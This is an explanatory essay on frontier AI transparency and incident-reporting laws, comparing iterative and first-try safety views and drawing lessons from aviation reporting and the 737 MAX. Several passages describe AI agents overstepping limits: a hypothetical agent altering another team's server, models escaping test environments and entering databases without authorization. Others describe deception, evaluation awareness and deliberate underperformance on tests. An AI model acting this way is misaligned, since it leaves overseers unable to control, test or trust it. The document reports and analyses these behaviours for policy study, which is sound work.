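# Transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI as the regulation that fits iterative safety

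## What iterative safety is and what it needs from the law

Frontier AI usually means the largest general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. These models now also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until 2025, the American companies that train them handled severe risks largely through voluntary promises. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced systems. The Act requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report certain failures to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not limit how capable a model may be. SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York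 and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties.

Supporters of such laws often start from a belief about how technologies become safe, and their opponents often start from the contrary one.

### Two views of how AI becomes safe

The iterative view is that people can make AI safe by repeatedly building systems, observing their failures and correcting them while failures are still survivable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds this view. Its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, commits the company to "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps and studying each one in use before releasing the next.

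The first-try view is that the decisive failure of a very capable AI would be irreversible, so safety must be right before anyone builds or runs such a system. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2026) wrote in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, "You only get one real shot at real ASI" (artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human).

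Each side grants part of the other's case. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, allows that people can "gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), who expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another researcher quoted in the discussion, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would leave some chances to learn. Yudkowsky answers that an experiment people can survive differs from the dangerous case for that very reason.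 An AI that reasons correctly will know that it cannot yet win, so its behavior in the experiment is poor evidence of what it will do once it can.

Nobody has settled this. A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, finds the central thesis of the recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

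One of Yudkowsky's examples matters to the iterative view even for readers who reject his conclusion. In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help its failing battery. They had planned for repair, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander. Learning from failure therefore requires that people survive it and that somebody can still find out what happened and change the system afterwards.

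### The feedback loop, step by step

A failure improves later systems only if people detect it, report it, analyse it, correct the cause and check that the correction worked.

A developer is testing a new agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. The agent's job is to tidy a database on one test server. Without being told to, it changes settings on a second server that belongs to another team. Nothing breaks. This is a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that cross limits its operator had set. It is also a near miss, because it caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so.

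At first, the only trace is in activity logs. The developer has most of them, and the other team or a cloud provider may have some. The event stays hidden if nobody reads the logs, or if the monitoring software checks each action separately. In a long task, each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI encountered this problem when using a long-running model internally, and described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Automatic monitors also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

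The next morning an engineer reads the logs. A few employees now know what happened, but nobody outside the company does. The company may decide, perhaps correctly, that it has nothing to report. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition includes loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. What happened overnight on the second server probably meets neither definition. People who expect a fine also have little reason to volunteer a report, which is why *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability in its review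 of incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries.

Analysis means working out why the agent did it. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever the obstacles. Its account may have had wider permissions than the job required, or it may have mistaken one server for the other. Each cause needs a different fix, and a description of the event is not enough to identify which one was responsible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Almost all of this has to come from the developer, who may not have kept it. A public office that has only a short form therefore knows little more than that something happened. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early call for developers to share incidents,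 already warned in a footnote that sharing is "only one part of the puzzle".

Correction also depends on the developer, since only the developer can retrain the model, narrow its permissions or hold back its release. Launch deadlines and competition can discourage all three. If the developer doesn't share what it learned, other companies with the same flaw carry on as before. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued for a public incident database because companies without a collective memory of failures repeat one another's mistakes.

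Finally, somebody has to run the corrected agent in the conditions that produced the failure, but the team that made the repair usually also grades it. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is an example. The model had acted outside its limits in ways that existing tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity and restored limited access. This completed the loop within one company, which is evidence for the iterative view. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own assessment, because it chose the cases, ran the replay (which could not reproduce the original conditions exactly)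 and rated the misses. It also published its account several weeks after restoring access.

### What the law can add

Legislators have several kinds of instrument available, and each acts on a different part of the loop.

| Instrument | In plain words | Step it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger which safeguards, and who decides | Detect; it also gives outsiders a commitment against which to judge a correction |
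| Incident report | The developer tells a public body about a defined kind of failure by a deadline | Report |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may pass on safety concerns, and the employer may not retaliate | Report, when the company stays silent |
| Independent verification | An outside body with access to the models and records assesses the developer's claims | Analyse and check |
| Liability | Injured people can sue the developer for compensation | Correct, by making neglect expensive |
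| Licence | The developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model | Check, before release |
| Capability cap | The law forbids building, training or deploying AI beyond a stated level of compute or capability | None directly; it keeps the most dangerous failures from arising |
| Shutdown power | An authority can order a developer to stop running a model | Correct, at once |

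Requirements with the same name can differ greatly in strength. A safety framework, for instance, is only as useful as what the developer puts into it. Before SB 53's final amendments, a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these frameworks, but required developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Brookings lists as an open question whether the published documents will carry meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate.

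Incident reports also vary. A bare duty to notify ends at the second step of the loop. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, with updates until they have resolved the matter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A developer has to do some analysis to complete such a report. Much then depends on whether the recipient has the staff and authority to act on it. Wei and Heim distinguish four things a recipient can do: share the information with others, disclose it to the public, audit the company or take regulatory action.

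"Shutdown" can refer to a developer's ability to shut down its model or to a public authority's power to order the developer to do so, and a law can provide one without the other. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to build in the capability for a full shutdown before it began to train a covered model.

The instruments also differ in timing. A licence comes before release, and liability usually comes after harm. California relied on neither alone and asked instead for continuing disclosure, so that lawmakers could learn from it when writing later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain this choice with an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench poor rules and one that waits may leave society exposed. They answer it with "trust but verify", a formula they trace to *The California Report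 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. A cap suits the first-try view because it does not depend on anyone learning from a failure in time.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the frameworks it examined across jurisdictions converge on published safety protocols, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all add security measures, most protect whistleblowers and many require incident reports.

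### Why the laws count compute and revenue

A law on frontier AI has to identify the companies it binds, and danger is hard to measure in advance. Legislators therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform that many, so a developer would need 30,000 such chips to finish in a little over three months. The developer has to buy or rent the chips and plan the run, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. It can't measure the model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

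Compute is still only a proxy for risk. A smaller model with better training methods can outperform a larger one, and the number of training operations doesn't indicate what tools or permissions an agent will have. There is also no agreed threshold. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations, while California uses 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order.

SB 53 places its heavier duties, including the published framework, only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies and university laboratories that could not easily meet these duties. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies came under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also reports the standard objection that a fixed threshold creates a "regulatory cliff": a company may train just below the compute line or arrange its business to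 stay under the revenue line. The compute line also leaves a gap in the feedback loop. If the agent on the second server came from a developer below that line, SB 53 would require no incident report even if somebody were hurt.

Even if the law covers the developer and the report arrives on time, the state only learns about the failure. The company still holds the logs and the model, and still decides whether to release it. The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and the AI incidents of 2026, bear on whether disclosure alone leads to correction or whether the loop also needs independent verification and someone with the power to intervene.

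## Why iterative views favour disclosure over capability caps

Someone who holds the iterative view could support almost any law that helps people notice and correct failures. In practice, many of those who hold it ask for disclosure first and resist a capability cap. Their argument has four premises:

1. People learn most of what they know about AI safety from systems that already work.
2. Developers hold most of that knowledge privately.
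3. A cap fixed today would rest on poor evidence and on a proxy for danger that ages.
4. Disclosure is cheap and reversible, and it produces the evidence that later rules need.

If all four premises are true, a legislature should require disclosure now and decide about caps when it knows more. No single text states the argument in this exact form. The premises come from a report that California's governor requested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, from two Princeton computer scientists, and from a joint article by two people who disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI.

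### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics for advice on governing generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It neither endorses nor opposes any bill.

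The group took the evidence dilemma from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research survey by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is a choice between entrenching poor rules by acting early and leaving people exposed by waiting. The report warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk later.

The evidence is thinnest for some of the gravest risks. By mid-2025 there was clear evidence that people used AI for scams and fake intimate images, and that models were biased and unreliable. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months. A strict rule that suits one of these forecasts makes little sense under the other.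 Early choices also tend to last. The working group cites the internet, where initial technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged.

The working group recommended laws that generate evidence, including public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after release. It trusted the companies' expertise but wanted outside checks as well, because tobacco companies had suppressed independent research and energy companies had internal documents on climate risk that the public did not see. The group did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Its examples of successful regulation were pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, which go well beyond disclosure, since a building code restricts what people may build.

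Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a similar strategy that he and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". Under this strategy, governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but acquire the information, staff and legal authority to impose them competently if they become necessary.

### How well the premises hold

The core of the iterative view is that people learn most of what they know about AI from working systems, which is OpenAI's reason for releasing models in steps. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, has some of the best examples. It argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means. In one example, the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed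 accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it could use information that it would not have when doctors needed a prediction. Testing also missed a problem with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its developers evidently did not expect conversations of more than a few turns, and it became erratic in longer ones.

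People could learn from these failures because they were visible and survivable, but they are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet seen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It also accepts theory, simulation and comparison with other industries. The premise is therefore sound for ordinary faults but uncertain for unprecedented ones.

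The evidence that developers hold the knowledge privately is stronger. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office and then OpenAI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI after working there on governance and alignment. They disagreed about SB 1047 both before and after writing the article, but they agreed that the most advanced research increasingly took place inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which rarely published it, and that somebody could build a system of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret. Their point doesn't depend on a forecast, because voters need to know what the companies are building whether they expect AI to matter about as much as word processing or to surpass human beings.

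Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they can't freely share what they learn. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

Some of the knowledge may not exist in writing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer can later use engineers' emails about safety concerns in court. A law that makes companies disclose only what they have recorded would reward those that record the least. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to have a duty to create the documents.

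This premise is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that the know-how for building capable models is already widespread. Someone who knows how to train a model still doesn't know how a particular company's newest model behaved in testing last week, and very few people do.

The third premise, about caps, is that nobody can yet measure danger well enough to set a limit, and that the usual substitute, training compute, becomes a less reliable measure over time. The California working group called current methods of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc", and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned that they become outdated within months. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gain much of their ability by using more computing power while they work on an answer, which a limit on training compute does not count. Developers have also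 needed less and less compute to reach a given level of performance, so a cap fixed at some number of operations permits more capable models every year.

Disclosure laws often use the same number. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it conceded that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. But a mistake does less harm in a disclosure law than in a cap. Casper and colleagues explain this by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. A company wrongly caught by a reporting threshold does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas nobody can use a model wrongly caught by a cap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*,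 propose to avoid part of the measurement problem by regulating large developers as companies, whatever models they build. That can work for disclosure but not for a cap, which has to specify the systems it forbids.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also object that controls on AI would be hard to enforce. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government trying to limit the spread of AI would have to keep adding controls, perhaps including licences for each release and limits on where researchers may travel. They compare this with the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which included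 export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

These arguments are stronger against some caps than others. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly criticize policies that restrict who may have powerful AI, and they fear that such policies would concentrate the market in a few companies. A cap that binds every developer equally would not favour incumbents in that way. The largest training runs still need tens of thousands of chips, so an authority could probably find them, at least for some years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that thresholds in AI laws be adjustable, and a legislature could make a cap adjustable too by letting an agency revise it.

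The evidence has also improved. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", because models had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without authorization. The premise is a good argument against a permanent numerical limit but a weaker one against a temporary limit.

The burden of disclosure depends on what the law requires. Anthropic proposed requiring little more than the leading companies were already doing. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and, for each model, a system card summarizing the tests, results and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested applying these rules to companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

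Ball and Kokotajlo asked for more disclosure. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, possibly through a government institute that kept the company's name secret. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its safety case, which is its argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. The company could redact sensitive parts, and no official would have to approve the argument before release. They also proposed whistleblower protections based on those in SB 1047.

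Disclosure is only partly reversible. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but nobody can recall information already public, and once rivals learn that one company has reached a capability, they know they can reach it too. Bullock acknowledges a different worry among some libertarians, that a government with new powers to gather information may go looking for problems to regulate. Casper and colleagues reply that reports lead to stricter rules only if policymakers find their content persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from its own access to information.

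The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disclosure produces useful evidence. Companies choose what to reveal when disclosure is voluntary, and a legal duty helps only if its definitions cover the events that matter. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports and the ability to investigate serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that some of that year's incidents could go unreported even under the EU's rules. Disclosure produces evidence to the extent that outsiders can tell whether a company's report is complete.

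### Objections and replies

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow if the evidence concerns the wrong kind of failure or comes too late to use. The main objections to disclosure-first regulation concern these two possibilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could learn from the failure that matters most, because nobody would survive to report it. If a capable AI behaves well until it can win, as Yudkowsky argues, years of reassuring reports would look the same whether the system was safe or waiting. On this reasoning, a disclosure law could do harm by making officials more confident as the danger grew. Casper and colleagues cite an engineering precedent, the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

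Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They also argue that organisations give AI systems consequential work only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

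That answers the fear of a system that takes its orders too literally, but not the fear of a deceptive one, which would pay for the paperclips to appear safe. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as a separate engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception, and that society can strengthen the defences around the model, such as the security of critical infrastructure. Their reply depends on detection keeping up with deception. They also reject the possibility of a sudden jump to superintelligence and limit their analysis to a world without it, so they dispute the objection's premise more than its reasoning. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. It still allows that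 Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

A related objection applies even without superintelligence, because some models can already recognise when people are testing them. The California working group reported in 2025 that this could lead evaluations to underestimate the harm a model would cause in use, though it considered the effects benign at the time. By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, the successor to the survey by Bengio's group, warned that such awareness was making it harder to test models before release, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. If a model behaves better under test than in use, a developer can publish every result honestly and still mislead its readers, and the law would give that false reassurance official backing.

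One reply is that people know about the problem because researchers looked for it and published what they found. A disclosure law can require developers to report how they ran a test and whether the model showed signs of recognising it, as well as the score. Incident reports also come from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, although a model that expects monitoring may behave carefully there too. The objection also applies to caps that forbid models scoring above a certain level on dangerous tasks, since a model can pass by deliberately performing badly. A limit on training compute avoids that problem because the developer and its chip supplier can count operations without testing the model.

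Casper and colleagues object to the demand for evidence itself. In their view, the available evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and toward whatever companies choose to reveal. Microsoft, for example, fixed the Bing chatbot but never published a report on what went wrong. The companies that face regulation also fund or employ many of the researchers. For decades, the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and in a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Bommasani later became one of the two lead writers of the California report, and Li,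 another co-author, was one of its three leaders.

But Casper and colleagues support disclosure. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive limits, and that it is a reason to pass process rules at once. Their criticism applies to people who cite missing evidence while opposing the laws that would supply it. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, records of computing use, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

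Supporters of such laws rarely say what evidence would persuade them that a cap had become necessary. Bommasani and his co-authors proposed a blueprint for matching policy responses to different conditions in society, but Casper and colleagues found it too vague to use. Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation for national security. Without a trigger agreed in advance, supporters can respond to each new incident by arguing for collecting more reports.

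### Whether small failures resemble the large one and come early enough

These objections depend on whether the failures that people survive have the same causes as the failure they might not survive, and on how much time passes between them. Much of the disagreement between the iterative and first-try views comes from different answers to these two factual questions.

| | Small failures appear years ahead | Small failures appear shortly before |
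|---|---|---|
| They share causes with the large failure | Disclosure can work, because legislators can tighten the rules as reports accumulate | Reports are informative, but they help only if an authority already has the power to act |
| They have different causes | Reports help to fix ordinary faults and may create false confidence about the worst one | Only limits already in place can help |

If the agent that changed settings on another team's server did so because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, a stronger agent with the same training would probably share the fault. A report on the small failure would then teach people something about the large one. But a stronger agent might stay within its limits only because it knows that engineers read the logs, in which case there would be no small failure to report. Both kinds of agent could exist at the same time, and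 a public office that received reports only about the first kind would not learn about the second.

The record so far gives some support to each side on timing. The incidents of 2026 reached the public while they were still survivable, as the iterative view predicts. But legislatures move slowly. California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, one of the lighter options. Winter and Bullock, in LawAI's *Radical Optionality*, assume that building the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years, and conclude that governments cannot wait until such systems exist. A warning eighteen months ahead may be useful only to a regulator that already has staff and authority. The case for disclosure is therefore much stronger if the state builds the capacity to respond at the same time.

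### Supporting disclosure does not mean opposing caps

Many people want both disclosure and capability caps. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts Bengio, Kokotajlo and Ball in the coalition for more transparency. It also explains why people who expect very powerful AI within a few years support disclosure. They fear that companies will not have time to prepare, and disclosure may be the only way for outsiders to find out what is happening. Kokotajlo later helped create AI 2040, a project that includes a proposal called Plan A. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats openness about data centres, experiments and training runs as one component of Plan A, alongside an agreement between the United States and China to keep AI development safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the calls to slow frontier development in September 2026, a year after his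 company endorsed SB 53.

A cap also needs disclosure to work. An authority can't enforce a limit on training compute unless developers or chip owners report how much they use, and it can't adjust the limit sensibly without knowing what models near it can do. In remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, which is another reason to want information even under a strict law. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the period in which only the developer has access to the model. A cap on training would avoid this problem because it applies before the model exists, but models below the cap could still fail inside the company.

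Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most restrictions on who may have powerful AI, but they agree with people who don't see AI as a normal technology on the value of transparency and auditing. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful", which is too strong if the published information is misleading or if legislators treat a disclosure law as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Supporters of a capability cap can accept disclosure as a first step, but they have reason to ask who will check the reports and what finding would lead to the next step.

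## Aviation: how incident reports lead to corrections

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington, when it hit a mountaintop in Virginia. All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to Code7700's *Case Study TWA 514*. The pilots had descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed confusing air traffic terminology and a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly.

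Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through an anonymous safety reporting programme that United had recently started. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that United warned its other pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The warning never reached TWA's pilots because there was no dependable way to share such information between airlines.

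United had completed most of the feedback loop for its own crews, but no office was responsible for recognising what the report meant for everyone else and telling them. A law requiring United to notify the regulator would not have saved Flight 514, because the FAA already had the report.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975 but asked NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants protection from penalties, while NASA receives and analyses the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has good reason not to report it if the office that reads the report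 can also suspend the pilot's certificate.

The protection is limited. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
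4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

These terms reward people for reporting mistakes quickly. They don't apply to deliberate violations or accidents, so the system can be lenient about near misses without excusing anyone who has caused a crash.

Reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and because it carries the reporter's name, an analyst can telephone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then returns the strip bearing the name to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of having filed on time. NASA removes identifying details from the record and destroys the original, so it has no name to give the FAA. By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and, by its own account, had never breached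 a reporter's confidentiality.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts to organisations able to address a hazard. Over the life of the system, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. The numbers show that tens of thousands of people a year are willing to describe their own errors to a government agency, but because reporting is voluntary, the growth in reports can't show whether flying has become more or less dangerous.

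The corrections are often small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather and to move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and it agreed to correct them. Reports also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

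NASA states that ASRS "has no direct authority to directly correct safety issues" and relies on the cooperation of others. Cooperation is usually enough when the fix needs only some paint, but a fix that is expensive or embarrasses a manufacturer may require somebody with more authority.

### From a report to an order

Because the NTSB does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, it can analyse accidents independently, including the regulator's part in them. In 2014, after investigating a battery fire on a Boeing 787, it criticised inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and the FAA's lax oversight of Boeing. But the NTSB can only recommend changes.

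The FAA can require a correction, mainly through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order for operators to inspect, repair or operate an aircraft in a certain way. In June 2020 it issued one about the panels over the engines of the Boeing 737 MAX. Workers polishing the engine pods had ground away some of the metal foil that shields the wiring from radio energy, which could have led to a loss of engine power. The directive required operators to inspect every 737 MAX, and make any necessary repairs, before the aircraft flew again. The FAA can also ground a whole model, as it did with the 787 in 2013 after two battery fires.

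With these powers added, aviation has every step of the feedback loop. Pilots report to NASA, the NTSB investigates, and the FAA orders corrections and checks that manufacturers and airlines make them. The system still depends on officials choosing to use their powers.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had been in service for 17 months. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight software called MCAS responded by forcing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the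 fullest account of what followed and strongly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of an existing procedure for regaining control. It had already decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS. On 3 December it completed an estimate of the risk to the fleet if pilots followed the directive but Boeing left the software unchanged. The calculation assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years, and it assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. It projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years. (Good Morning America gave the fleet's lifetime as about 45 years, which would spread the same crashes more thinly.)

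Those totals are alarming, but the same figures could make a short delay look safe. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would fly 144,000 aircraft-years in total, so 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying that winter, and the FAA expected new software by July 2019. By this rough arithmetic, the chance of another crash before the software was fixed was about 2%.

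The estimate depended on how often pilots would respond correctly. If one in ten failed to, the same method would give roughly 150 crashes. The fleet's record already gave some reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. About 240 of the aircraft were in service when Flight 610 crashed, so the fleet had flown for at most 340 aircraft-years and had lost one aircraft. A single crash is weak evidence of a rate, and the FAA expected its directive to leave pilots better prepared, but one crash in 340 aircraft-years is far more frequent than the one in 9,600 that the estimate implied.

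Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a reaction within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. The FAA's analysis therefore lacked a result that Boeing had known about for six years.

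The aircraft stayed in service, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, later told investigators he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

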